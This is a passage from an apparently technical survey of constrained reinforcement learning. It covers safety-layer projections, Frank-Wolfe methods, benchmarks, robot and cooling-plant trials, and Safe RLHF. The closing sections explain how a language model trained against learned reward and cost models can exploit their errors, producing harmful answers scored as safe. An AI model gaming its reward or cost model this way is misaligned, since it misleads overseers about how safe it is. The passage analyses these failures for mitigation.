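Jᵀ ∇Q(s, P(u)),

where J is the matrix of derivatives of P. Inside the allowed set the layer changes nothing, and J is the identity. Suppose instead that the proposal breaks one linear limit, n·a ≤ L, where n has length 1. Then

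P(u) = u − (n·u − L) n and J = I − nnᵀ,

so the policy receives ∇Q − (n·∇Q) n. The projection removes the part of the gradient that points across the boundary and keeps the part that runs along it.

In the earlier safety-layer example, the signal's sensitivity was (1, 2) and the layer changed the proposal (1, 1) to (0.6, 0.2). If ∇Q is (1, 0) at that point, the policy receives the gradient (0.8, −0.4). If ∇Q is (1, 2), the policy receives zero, which does no harm because no allowed action lies further in that direction. But the policy also receives zero if ∇Q is (−1, −2), even though moving in that direction would reach a better action inside the allowed set.

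In one dimension there is no direction along the boundary, so the whole gradient disappears. Lin and colleagues give the example of actions that must not be negative. If the network proposes −3 and the best action is 1, the layer executes 0, as it would for every proposal near −3. The same happens at a corner: with the limits a₁ ≤ 1 and a₂ ≤ 1, the layer maps the proposal (2, 3) and every proposal near it to (1, 1). In general, each independent active limit removes one dimension of the gradient.

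A curved boundary also shrinks the part of the gradient that survives projection. Projecting a proposed action u onto a disc of radius R multiplies the gradient component along the edge by R/‖u‖, so only a fifth of it remains when ‖u‖ = 5R.

### Critic values for actions the agent never took

A program can avoid differentiating the projection by following ∇Q(s, u), the critic's gradient at the proposed action. Lin and colleagues' simplest baseline, DDPG with projection, does this. But its critic learns only from executed actions, so its values outside the allowed set are extrapolations. The gradient there is usually nonzero but may point in any direction.

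A third arrangement treats the safety layer as part of the environment. The program stores the proposals, and the critic learns the value of proposing u, including the effect of the correction. These values are well defined everywhere. But an accurate critic would assign the same value to all proposals that lead to the same executed action, so its gradient would vanish in the same directions as before. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this a flat-lining critic.

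| Critic learns from | Policy follows the gradient at | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Executed actions | The proposal | The critic has no data there |
| Executed actions | The executed action, through the layer | The projection removes part of the gradient |
| Proposals | The proposal | An accurate critic is flat across the boundary |

### Frank–Wolfe policy optimization

Lin and colleagues start with problems that have finitely many states. Their method, Frank–Wolfe policy optimization (FWPO), keeps a table with one allowed action θ(s) for each state. The set K(s) of allowed actions must be closed, bounded and convex. After evaluating the current policy, the program computes for every state

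c(s) = the action c in K(s) that maximises ∇Q(s, θ(s))·c,

g(s) = ∇Q(s, θ(s))·(c(s) − θ(s)),

θ(s) ← θ(s) + α(s) (c(s) − θ(s)), with α(s) = (1 − γ) μ g(s)/(L D(s)²).

Here μ is the smallest probability of starting in any state, L now bounds how quickly the gradient of the return changes, and D(s) is the diameter of K(s). The oracle that finds c(s) solves a small linear problem over actions, whereas the oracle for a policy mixture needs a full training run.

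For example, suppose the allowed actions form the disc u₁² + u₂² ≤ 0.05, whose radius is about 0.224. The current action is the centre, and ∇Q is (3, 4). The oracle returns the point on the edge in that direction, 0.224 × (3, 4)/5, or about (0.134, 0.179), and the gap g is 1.12. With α = 0.5, the new action is (0.067, 0.089). It lies between two allowed points, so it needs no projection.

The published algorithm does not cap the step size at 1, but it should. If L is small, the formula can give a value above 1, and the step may then leave the allowed set.

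The convergence proof adds up the improvements. Let G² be the sum of g(s)² over all states, and D the largest diameter. Each round raises the return by at least (1 − γ)²μ²G²/(2LD²). Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total rise cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the values of G² over all rounds add up to at most

2LD²/((1 − γ)³μ²).

The smallest G in T rounds therefore shrinks as O(T^(−1/2)). With γ = 0.99, 100 equally likely starting states and L = D = 1, the sum is at most 2 × 10¹⁰, so the theorem guarantees a gap of at most 1 only after about 20 billion rounds. The L in the proof also grows as 1/(1 − γ)³. More usefully, the theorem shows that the policy never gets worse in any state when the action values are exact. As with other non-concave problems, a gap of zero does not prove that the policy is optimal.

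### The neural version

A neural network may propose an action outside the allowed set, so the neural version, NFWPO, does need a projection. For each state in a batch it computes a reference action

ã = P(u) + α (c − P(u)),

where c is the oracle's answer for the gradient ∇Q(s, P(u)). The program then holds ã fixed and takes one gradient step on the squared error ‖u − ã‖². It projects the proposal but never differentiates the projection. It also evaluates the critic only at allowed actions, which avoids the second fault.

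Suppose the network proposes (−1, 0) on the same disc and ∇Q is (5, 0). The layer executes (−0.224, 0), and differentiating through it would give a gradient of exactly zero. NFWPO's oracle returns (0.224, 0). With α = 0.5, the reference action is (0, 0), so the regression pulls the proposal back towards the disc.

The descent direction on the squared error is, apart from a factor of 2,

(P(u) − u) + α (c − P(u)).

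The first term would also appear if the program penalised the squared distance between the proposal and the allowed set. Only the second term comes from Frank–Wolfe. In the example with α = 0.01, a typical setting in later experiments, the first term is more than 170 times as long as the second. NFWPO is therefore partly a distance penalty, and a fair test of the Frank–Wolfe step has to compare NFWPO with methods that also penalise distance.

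### Bikes, networks and robots

Lin and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds. In the bike-sharing tasks, the agent distributes 90 bikes over three stations or 150 over five, and each station holds at most 35. In the network task, the agent divides three data flows among candidate paths, and no link may carry more than 50 packets per second. The two simulated robots are Reacher, a two-jointed arm whose torques must lie in the disc described above, and HalfCheetah, whose total power is limited to 20.

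The table shows average returns over the final ten evaluations. The first row is FWPO for the three-station problem and NFWPO for the rest.

| Method | 3 stations | 5 stations | Network | Reacher | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank–Wolfe | −1,673 | −15,132 | 13,771 | −4.76 | 6,513 |
| DDPG, projection | −2,255 | −16,123 | 1,514 | −11.15 | 2,747 |
| DDPG, projection and reward penalty | −2,308 | −16,123 | 9,010 | −8.66 | 3,065 |
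| DDPG, differentiated layer | – | −16,686 | 1,668 | −7.25 | 1,399 |
| SAC, projection | – | – | – | −10.50 | 4,874 |

PPO, TRPO and FOCOPS, each with a projection, did worse than SAC on both robots.

The Frank–Wolfe methods performed best on every task, though with five stations they led by only about 6 per cent. In that task, Lin and colleagues also measured the gradient on both sides of the differentiated layer. The gradient was always non-zero behind the layer and mostly close to zero in front of it, which is direct evidence that the projection removed it. In the three-station task, the baselines had the other fault, mostly evaluating the critic at forbidden actions.

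These tasks are hard for projection because the allowed actions fill so little of the action space. The numbers of bikes must add up to a fixed total, which leaves only a thin slice of possible allocations, and the Reacher disc covers only 4 per cent of the square of possible torques. NFWPO learned to stay within the constraints. On HalfCheetah, only 3 per cent of its proposed actions needed correction, compared with more than 75 per cent for PPO, TRPO and SAC.

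None of the baselines combined a penalty in the reward with a critic that learned from proposed actions, so they leave open how well that combination would work. One baseline had the penalty, but its critic learned from executed actions.

### The 2023 benchmark

Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) tested that combination in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*. They compared 13 algorithms on four simulated robots with various limits, using ten seeds each. Most of the algorithms used TD3, a refined version of DDPG, and the rest used SAC. Two of the tasks reused Lin and colleagues' limits for Reacher and HalfCheetah. The Reacher scores are not comparable between the papers because the simulators differ.

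| Method | Reacher, disc | HalfCheetah, power | Hopper, two limits | Walker2d, two limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, critic on executed actions | −4.65 | 6,062 | 987 | 856 |
| TD3, critic on proposals | 17.81 | 8,255 | 3,179 | 3,959 |
| TD3, critic on proposals, penalty | 19.70 | 8,475 | 3,261 | 4,102 |
| NFWPO with TD3's refinements | 19.70 | 6,213 | 1,785 | 3,408 |
| SAC, critic on proposals, penalty | 19.45 | 9,973 | 2,992 | 4,127 |

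Most of the improvement on these four tasks came from changing what the critic learns from, and the penalty added a smaller gain. The change to the critic does not restore the gradient that an accurate critic would lose, so the second fault seems to have done more harm than the zero-gradient problem in this benchmark.

NFWPO scored about the same on HalfCheetah in both studies, 6,513 and 6,213, but its lead disappeared because the baselines were much stronger. Outside Reacher, it did worse than TD3 with proposals and a penalty on five of the six tasks. On Reacher, it beat that method on four of six constrained tasks and tied on the disc. It also beat ordinary TD3 when Reacher had no extra limit, by 18.47 to 17.57, so part of its lead there is probably unrelated to constraints.

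The differentiated layer also did better than in Lin and colleagues' experiments, scoring 19.12 on the disc. This is plausible because a disc has no corners, so part of the gradient remains unless it is exactly perpendicular to the edge. In a separate comparison on HalfCheetah with small batches, the layer scored 7,053 and NFWPO 5,984, the reverse of the 2021 ranking. The reason for the reversal is unclear because the two studies used different base algorithms and settings, and Kasaura and colleagues evaluated the best policy from each run.

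Kasaura and colleagues timed the first 1,000 gradient steps on HalfCheetah. The differentiated layer was so slow that they reduced the batch size from at least 100 to 16 to include it on the larger robots. NFWPO's running time also grew considerably with the batch size, since it needs a projection and an oracle call for every state in the batch. When the critic learns from proposals, the program projects only the actions it executes. Kasaura and colleagues therefore recommend SAC with a critic trained on proposals as a first choice.

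### Policy or environment

Markgraf and colleagues analysed whether to treat the projection as part of the policy, and differentiate through it, or as part of the environment, and train the critic on the proposed actions. They prove that the best achievable return is the same in both cases. Any action that can be executed under one arrangement can also be executed under the other, so they differ only in the learning process.

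Some algorithms, such as advantage actor-critic (A2C), produce identical updates under both arrangements. A2C has a stochastic policy and a critic that estimates only state values. Its update multiplies the gradient of the proposal's log-probability by an advantage calculated from rewards and state values, and neither factor contains the derivative of the projection. The proof does not cover PPO or SAC.

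A random policy's proposals may also fall in the allowed set by chance. In the one-dimensional example, if the proposals have a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1, about one in 740 is positive, so there is still a signal, but rarely.

With TD3, whose policy is deterministic, differentiating through the safety layer always loses the part of the gradient that points across the boundary. If the layer is treated as part of the environment, the critic evaluates proposed actions, and that part is lost only to the extent that the critic is accurate. The critic's errors may leave a useful slope, so Markgraf and colleagues expected the layer to do less harm when placed there.

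They also compared three penalties on the distance between the proposed and executed actions:

- a penalty in the reward, for a layer in the environment,
- an extra term in the policy's loss, for a layer in the policy,
- a second critic that predicts the discounted sum of future penalties, also for a layer in the policy.

The extra loss term can move a proposal only to the boundary. The second critic accounts for later corrections, so it can also push proposals into the interior. A reward penalty alone would not fix a differentiated layer, because the program would still multiply the critic's gradient by the same J.

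The table shows TD3's average returns over seven training runs. For the penalised versions, the returns are those for the best of four penalty weights. The last column gives the running time of the differentiated layer relative to that of a layer in the environment, both without penalties.

| Task | Environment | Policy | Environment, reward penalty | Policy, loss term | Policy, second critic | Relative time |
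|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −8.1 | −7.5 | 6.0 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −49.3 | −44.3 | 12.0 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 | −31.0 | 3.6 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −13.6 | −12.6 | 12.3 |

Without a penalty, treating the layer as part of the environment worked better on three of the four tasks, as predicted. With the best penalty, treating it as part of the policy gave the higher average return on three. However, choosing the penalty weight by final score favours the penalised versions, and returns varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 20 on the navigation task. On that task, the best allowed action usually lies on the boundary, which may be why the simple loss term was enough.

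In principle, a distance penalty leaves the best achievable return unchanged, because the policy can propose the corrected action itself and earn the same reward with no penalty. In practice, raising the reward penalty's weight from 0.1 to 2 on the pendulum lowered the return from −13.2 to −45.5.

### Maps that keep more of the gradient

Another option is to replace the nearest-point projection with a different map. Kasaura and colleagues tested one that moves a proposed action towards a fixed centre inside the allowed set until it reaches the boundary. With TD3, this map scored 9,165 on the HalfCheetah power task, more than any other TD3 method. It still loses the part of the gradient that points towards the centre, and on the Reacher disc it is identical to the nearest-point projection.

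Kasaura and colleagues' own variant, radial squashing, shrinks all proposals smoothly towards the centre, so no part of the gradient is exactly zero, though it can become very small. For a proposal three times as far from the centre as the boundary, the radial part of the gradient shrinks to about 1 per cent of its size. With SAC, radial squashing did badly on two Reacher tasks, and they leave the reasons to future research.

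An unrolled correction replaces the exact projection with several gradient steps that reduce the constraint violation, and the program differentiates through those steps. In *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024) report that Linrui Zhang and colleagues used such corrections with a learned safety critic in 2023.

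Suppose the limit is linear and each step halves the excess over it. After five steps, 3 per cent of the excess remains, and so does 3 per cent of the gradient across the boundary. These fractions are always equal for a linear limit, so a correction that nearly removes the violation also nearly removes this part of the gradient. With a curved cost function the fractions can differ, but a fixed number of steps is then not guaranteed to reach the allowed set.

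### Learning the allowed actions first

Theile and colleagues' method, action mapping, trains two networks in turn. The first takes a state and a vector z of arbitrary numbers and outputs an action. It learns to spread its outputs evenly over the feasible actions, using a program that checks whether an action is feasible. The second network then learns which z to choose, using an ordinary algorithm such as PPO or SAC. If the first network were perfect, the second would face an unconstrained problem.

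Training on z also helps when the allowed set consists of separate pieces. If an aircraft can pass an obstacle on either side, the first network can place the two groups of paths next to each other in z, so a small change in z switches the path from one side to the other. With a projection onto the nearest allowed action, the proposal must change much more to switch sides.

Theile and colleagues trained three agents per method on two tasks. In the first, a simulated arm with seven joints had to avoid up to 20 obstacles, and the feasibility check was exact. Action mapping and projection both learned much faster than PPO alone, and action mapping had slightly higher returns and fewer violations. Replacing any remaining infeasible action with no movement eliminated the violations.

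In the second task, an aircraft that could not stop had to collect targets among 30 obstacles, with only an approximate feasibility check. Action mapping clearly outperformed projection. SAC hardly learned, and a version with a cost weight was slightly safer but did not learn to collect targets. The paper shows these results as curves. Action mapping gives no strict guarantee, because the first network sometimes produces forbidden actions. It also needs the feasibility check before the main training begins.

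### Rejecting forbidden proposals

The simplest way to avoid a projection is to sample actions until one is allowed. Hung, Sun and Hsieh (2025) use this idea in ARAM, the method presented in *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs*. Sampling this way only requires testing whether an action is allowed, so the allowed set need not be convex. However, a policy that proposes allowed actions 1 per cent of the time needs 100 draws on average.

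To raise that share, ARAM adds the rejected proposals to the decision process. A forbidden action leaves the agent in the same state, earns no reward and incurs a penalty K. Hung and colleagues prove that this augmented process has the same optimal policies as the original for any weighting of reward and penalty. Any allowed action would be better than proposing forbidden actions forever, which would keep the agent in one state collecting penalties.

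The proof assumes that rewards are never negative. With a weight of 0.9 on reward, 0.1 on the penalty and K = 0.1, the weighted penalty for each rejection is 0.01. If every allowed action had a reward of −1, the agent would do better to stay where it is. A designer with negative rewards has to rescale them first, as Hung and colleagues suggest.

ARAM uses a version of SAC that learns policies for many weightings at once, so there is no single penalty weight to tune during training. Hung and colleagues tested it on eight tasks with five seeds. Its learning curves were generally the best, and the other methods typically solved 100 to 100,000 times as many quadratic programs. A million evaluation steps on HalfCheetah took 57 seconds with ARAM, compared with 180 for NFWPO and 254 for SAC with projection and a penalty.

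NFWPO still proposed allowed actions more often than ARAM on four tasks, including HalfCheetah, where 97 per cent of its proposed actions were allowed, compared with 78 per cent for ARAM. The comparison of returns may also have put SAC with projection, the strongest method from the 2023 benchmark, at a disadvantage. Hung and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.001 for it, more than three times the 0.0003 that Kasaura and colleagues used on HalfCheetah.

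Acceptance-rejection works better with some algorithms than others. In Theile and colleagues' robot-arm test, PPO with resampling learned faster than PPO alone at first, then became unstable. They suspect that errors in PPO's probability ratios caused the instability. Rejection makes each allowed action more likely than it was under the original policy, and the ratio is wrong unless the program accounts for this.

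### When plain projection is enough

Plain projection works well when the limits seldom affect the actions that matter. Kasaura and colleagues tested Reacher with power limits of 0.3, 1 and 3. TD3 with a critic trained on executed actions, the weakest method on the disc, scored between 17.3 and 17.6. This was about the same as without any extra limit, so the special methods had little room to improve on it.

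If the safety layer intervenes often, the critic should learn from the actions the policy proposes. Markgraf and colleagues consider this setup, with no reward penalty, a strong baseline, especially when a suitable penalty weight is hard to find. In the building-energy task, TD3 did better without a penalty than with any of the four penalty weights.

Actor-critic methods with a stochastic policy can also lose gradients behind a safety layer. On the pendulum, A2C with plain projection had an average return of −177, and adding a distance penalty to the loss raised it to about −7. A short trial of this penalty is therefore worthwhile before a designer turns to NFWPO or a learned map.

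The number of corrections also matters if the layer is slow or may be unavailable later. On the quadrotor, TD3 with plain projection still needed 194 corrections per episode after training, so it flies safely only while the layer keeps correcting it. When the reward penalty had a weight of 2, TD3 needed 46.

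## Use on robots, industrial plant and language models, from 2022

In a simulated benchmark, researchers choose the cost limit, and exceeding it harms no one. In practical applications, the limits come from users, building managers or motor manufacturers, and the agent may have to learn on the equipment it controls. Since 2022, several teams have reported results from video encoding, cooling plants and walking robots. Others have applied learned cost weights to language models, where no sensor can measure the cost.

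### A bitrate limit for online video

A video encoder can compress each frame more or less strongly. Lighter compression gives a better picture but uses more bits. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to choose the compression level for each frame in VP9, a video format that YouTube uses widely. The user sets a target bitrate (256 to 768 kilobits per second in the experiments), and the agent should produce the best picture it can within that limit. The agent builds on MuZero, a planning algorithm previously used to master chess and Go.

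A learned cost weight in the style of RCPO did badly on this problem. The right weight is the gain in quality from one more unit of bitrate. This gain differs between videos and between targets, so the program would need a separate weight for every pair of video and target.

Mandhane and colleagues replaced the weight with a comparison against the agent's own past results, which they call self-competition. For each pair of video and target, the program keeps moving averages of the picture quality and of the excess over the target. If the new encoding or the average exceeds the target, the agent earns +1 when the new excess is no larger than the average and −1 otherwise. If both meet the target, the agent earns +1 when quality is at least as high as the average and −1 otherwise. The agent therefore learns to meet the target first and improve quality second, and the designer doesn't have to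 choose how to weight bits against quality.

The table compares the controllers on 3,062 five-second clips, each encoded at nine targets. The last column shows the change in bitrate relative to libvpx, the standard VP9 encoder, at equal picture quality. The second self-competition agent also received a reward for saving bits.

| Controller | Over target | Over by more than 5% | Within 5% of target | Bitrate at equal quality |
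|---|---|---|---|---|
| libvpx | 64.0% | 6.1% | 71.3% | – |
| Learned cost weight | 25.8% | 25.5% | 0.7% | +256% |
| Self-competition | 20.3% | 2.0% | 84.1% | −4.7% |
| Self-competition, saving bits | 16.1% | 2.3% | 70.1% | −6.3% |

With the learned weight, about a quarter of encodings exceeded the target by more than 5 per cent, and nearly three quarters fell more than 5 per cent short of it. One would expect this from applying a single trade-off to very different videos. These figures come from one stable run, found after several rounds of tuning, whereas those for self-competition are averages over five seeds.

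Violations during training did not matter, because the program could discard a bad encoding. DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average bitrate saving of 4 per cent on a portion of YouTube's live traffic, but does not report how often live encodings exceeded their targets. Anton Zhernov, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2022) that the system was in use on most YouTube videos.

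### Cooling two working buildings

A cooling agent that learns on a working plant can make people uncomfortable or strain the machinery. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran such an agent at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic, aiming to use as little energy as possible. They worked with the facility managers and Trane, which supplied the control system, to draw up 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings.

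Every five minutes, the program samples 100,000 actions that meet the action limits. For each one, a group of neural networks predicts the energy use and the highest or lowest value that each limited reading will reach within a set period. If μ is the average prediction for a reading, σ the disagreement between the networks and u an upper limit, the program discards the action unless

μ + ασ ≤ u,

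where α sets the degree of caution. From the remaining actions it usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a margin for disagreement, and sometimes it explores.

This safety filter chooses an action from a list instead of correcting a proposed one. It has no policy network, so there is no policy gradient for a projection to block. It can also look further ahead than Dalal and colleagues' one-step layer. But its networks learn from what happened after each action under earlier controllers, so their forecasts are less reliable when the agent's later actions differ from those controllers' actions.

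Luo and colleagues considered a penalty for breaking the limits on sensor readings, but found it very hard to get penalty values from the people who ran the plants. Even stating the limits was difficult, because some combinations left no allowed action and the team had to work out with the managers which limits were necessary. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the agent returned control to the existing controller when it had no safe action.

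The old controller's records were of limited use for learning. That controller followed fixed rules and often repeated the same actions, so a network could predict the readings well while ignoring the actions. Dalal and colleagues had seen a similar problem with repetitive data. Luo and colleagues tested whether each prediction changed in the expected direction when they changed an action, and favoured data the agent had collected itself.

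Each trial lasted three months, with the agent and the old controller running on alternate days. After adjustment for weather and cooling demand, the agent used 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the other building. Engineers had tuned the old controller beforehand, so the saving compared with a typical plant might be larger.

The agent broke the limits on sensor readings about as often as the old controller did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the team revised those limits during the trial. The agent saved energy without obviously making the plant less safe, but the filter did not prevent every violation. The economics survey classes the work as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

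### Training walking robots in simulation

Robot researchers usually train a policy in simulation and then copy it to the robot. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), Kim, Oh and colleagues therefore consider safe exploration unimportant. They use constraints mainly to save the work of tuning reward weights.

Researchers trained controllers for seven simulated robots, weighing from 11 to 135 kilograms, with 11 limits each. They took the allowed ranges for motor speed and torque from the robots' description files. They chose the other limits themselves, including one that let up to 2.5 per cent of joint readings fall outside a range. All seven robots met every limit, and the researchers adjusted only one reward weight between robots.

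Their method adds a logarithmic barrier, log(d − C(π))/t, to the return for each limit. Its gradient is that of a cost weight equal to

1/(t(d − C(π))),

so the weight rises as the policy approaches the limit. The logarithm does not exist once the cost is over the limit. The program therefore replaces d by the larger of d and C(π) + αd, which keeps the current policy just inside. As a result, the weight can never exceed 1/(tαd), apart from the program's rescaling of advantages, and a strong enough reward gradient can hold the policy above its limit.

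The test results fit this explanation. With t = 100 and α = 0.02, the robot's unwanted body movement averaged 0.32, below the limit of 0.35. Raising either t or α tenfold lowers the largest possible weight tenfold, and the averages were then 0.45 and 0.44, both above the limit.

Kim and colleagues also gave an example of the tuning needed for a trotting gait with little foot slippage and no contact between the body and the ground. It took nine rounds of adjustment and weights of up to 10,000 with penalties, but three rounds with limits, one for each requirement. Although this is a single example from the method's designers, it shows why engineers might prefer to set a slippage limit of 0.1 metres per second rather than tune a penalty weight.

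*Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion* (Lee, Schroth and colleagues, 2023) compared five methods, two of them in modified forms, on a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal C. The robot's joints had to stay below 6 radians per second, and the aim was to have no violations. The table shows the result the researchers selected for each method.

| Method | Settings tried | Reward | Violations per episode |
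|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring the limit | – | 24.96 | 533 |
| P3O | 5 | 24.13 | 0.96 |
| P3O, normalised | 1 | 24.13 | 0.49 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 23.68 | 0.99 |
| Logarithmic barrier, normalised | 5 | 24.67 | 1.33 |
| CRPO | 5 | 22.28 | 0.96 |
| FOCOPS | 5 | 22.65 | 15.82 |

Normalising rescales the cost advantages to the same spread as the reward advantages, so that a penalty weight of 1 has a similar effect on every task. Without it, the researchers had to raise P3O's weight from 1 to 120. PPO-Lagrangian was sensitive to its starting weight, because the weight cannot fall when the cost limit is zero. In the first attempt, the robot hardly did its task and earned a reward of just 1.7.

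The ranking does not carry over to other robots. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained BRUCE, a 70-centimetre humanoid, to walk using at most 60 joules of motor energy per 24-second episode. Over ten seeds, PPO-Lagrangian reached the limit quickly and steadily. P3O also met it but took longer, and CRPO was unstable. The logarithmic barrier either missed the limit or made the robot too cautious, depending on its coefficient. None of nine fixed energy penalties produced both low energy use and stable walking.

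Huang and colleagues used only two limits because training became less stable as they added more. They suggest that a humanoid has fewer acceptable ways to move than a four-legged robot, although one of the robots Kim and colleagues trained with 11 limits was a humanoid. *PPO-EAL* (2026) compared methods on ANYmal C with limits on joint position, speed and torque. Only PPO-Lagrangian and two versions of the paper's own method met all the requirements.

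BRUCE's energy limit of 60 joules, unlike a motor rating, was chosen by tuning. The researchers wanted the lowest energy that still allowed stable walking, and they found it by changing the limit in steps, which took around four hours. When the designer has no particular limit in mind, the limit becomes another setting to tune, though a limit in joules is easier to interpret than a reward weight.

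### Measurements on real robots

Kim and colleagues ran their controller on Raibo, a four-legged robot, and recorded about 25 minutes of sensor data on a hiking route and a campus. The table shows the share of joint readings outside the allowed range.

| Limited quantity | Permitted | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Joint speed | 2.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
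| Joint torque | 2.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The real robot met all three limits easily. Its task may have been easier than in simulation, where the terrain was different. The robot's sensors could not measure the other eight quantities directly, so the test does not cover them.

Lee and colleagues tested a robot with wheels on its legs. They set the limits at 6 radians per second and 75 newton metres of torque, although the motors could handle about 8 radians per second and 100 newton metres. They compared normalised P3O with PPO trained on fixed penalties. Both policies sometimes exceeded the speed and torque limits they had been set.

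On a block 20 centimetres high, the P3O policy exceeded the speed limit in two short peaks but kept the torque within bounds. It slowed down before stepping off, whereas the PPO policy sped up and broke the limits much more. The paper shows these results as curves from individual runs, so they indicate a difference in behaviour but not a violation rate. The training limits were stricter than the motors' real limits, so a short violation did not necessarily cause damage.

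*CaT* (2024) penalizes breaking a limit with a chance of losing all future reward. The resulting policy took a real four-legged robot, Solo, over obstacles. It seems essential that the loss is only a chance, not a certainty. In simulation, a version that ended the episode at every violation learned nothing, probably because an untrained robot always breaks some limit and so never receives useful feedback.

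Huang and colleagues report that the constrained policy on the humanoid robot BRUCE used about 2.3 times less energy than PPO and 6 times less than a conventional model-based controller. They describe this as the first energy-efficient walking on a real humanoid trained with constrained reinforcement learning. The figures include only motor energy, since heat and friction losses are hard to measure.

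### Safe RLHF: helpfulness as reward, harm as cost

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly, while staying close to its original behaviour. In decision-process terms, the state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and an episode is one answer.

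Dai and colleagues' *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a reward model R on judgments of helpfulness and a separate cost model C on judgments of harm, rather than using a single preference score that mixes helpfulness with harmlessness. It then trains the language model to maximise the average of R while keeping the average of C at or below a limit d that the developer chooses.

The cost model learns from pairs of answers in which people mark the more harmful one and also label each answer as safe or unsafe. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out the loss. With y₁ for the more harmful answer and y₂ for the other, it is

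−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and s is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term gives the more harmful answer a higher cost. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it, which gives the score a natural boundary.

Training is a form of PPO-Lagrangian. The reward and cost are zero at every token except the last, where the reward model and the cost model each score the complete answer. The program updates the multiplier λ from a moving average of the cost scores and divides the combined objective by 1 + λ. It splits the penalty for drifting from the original model equally between reward and cost, so the penalty's strength stays constant as λ changes.

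Safe answers have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. With d = 0, a model can meet the constraint by giving nine answers with a cost of −1 for every answer with a cost of 9. Sengupta and colleagues found the same error cancellation in their warehouse, but here it occurs between the answers of a single policy. A developer who cares about the share of harmful answers would do better to limit that share directly. Violations during training matter less because the answers go to the scoring models, not to users.

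### When the cost is itself a prediction

The cost model used to train a language model is a neural network trained on a limited set of judgments, and it will score some harmful answers as safe. Training the language model then favours those answers if they also earn a high reward. A robot's torque sensor may drift, but the robot's policy cannot easily learn to exploit the error.

Suppose the two-action example has a third action that earns 3 and has a true cost of 1, like the risky action, but the cost model gives it a cost of 0. The best policy under the limit of 0.4 on measured cost always takes this third action. Its measured cost is 0, but its true cost is 1, two and a half times the limit. A learned weight makes the failure harder to notice, because λ falls to zero, as it would if the limit were easy to meet.

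Meeting the limit therefore shows only that the predicted cost is low. *BeaverTails* (2023) applied PPO-Lagrangian to the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca and used scores from a cost model to compare its answers before and after training. This comparison can confirm that the optimisation worked, but people or an independent test have to judge whether the answers became less harmful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends new human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests for reward models, and the same advice applies to cost models.

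*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that, as training against a reward model continues, the predicted score typically keeps rising, while the true quality improves only at first and then often declines. Gao and colleagues (2023) trained smaller reward models to imitate a large "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judges. They found this over-optimisation persistently when optimising against the smaller models, although larger reward models and more data reduced it.

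### Stopping before the reward model fails

In a second 2023 paper, Moskovitz and colleagues, who also developed ReLOAD, used a constraint to prevent over-optimisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the method and applies it with a neural reward model in place of the original rule-based scores. The researchers first train a policy to maximise the reward model without a penalty for drifting from the original model. They then plot the reward model's scores against the gold scores and note where the two diverge.

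The main training run keeps the policy as close as possible to the original language model, subject to reaching the target score. A Lagrange multiplier sets how strongly the policy is pushed towards that score. Ordinary RLHF instead maximises the score and penalises distance from the original model.

The method needs a trusted judge to find the right target score, at least for the first run. That target may be too high for another run, because a model could reach the same score with answers that the reward model overrates. Keeping the model close to the original makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

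### Language-model methods of 2025 and 2026

Later work still separates reward from cost but changes how training enforces the limit. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the learned weight to models that handle images as well as text, and uses the same moving average of cost scores. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets minimum scores for several objectives at once and uses optimistic updates, as ReLOAD does.

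*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists three other successors to Safe RLHF. HC-RLHF requires the limit to hold with high confidence. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, because safe answers can offset harmful ones in an average. SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates an answer.

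Even with these changes, the methods still depend on judgments of harm. If a guarantee gives 99 per cent confidence that the cost model's score is low, it does not give the same confidence that the answer is harmless. A better optimiser may even produce more harmful answers, because it is more likely to find those to which the cost model wrongly gives low scores.

### Why a safety layer for each token fits poorly

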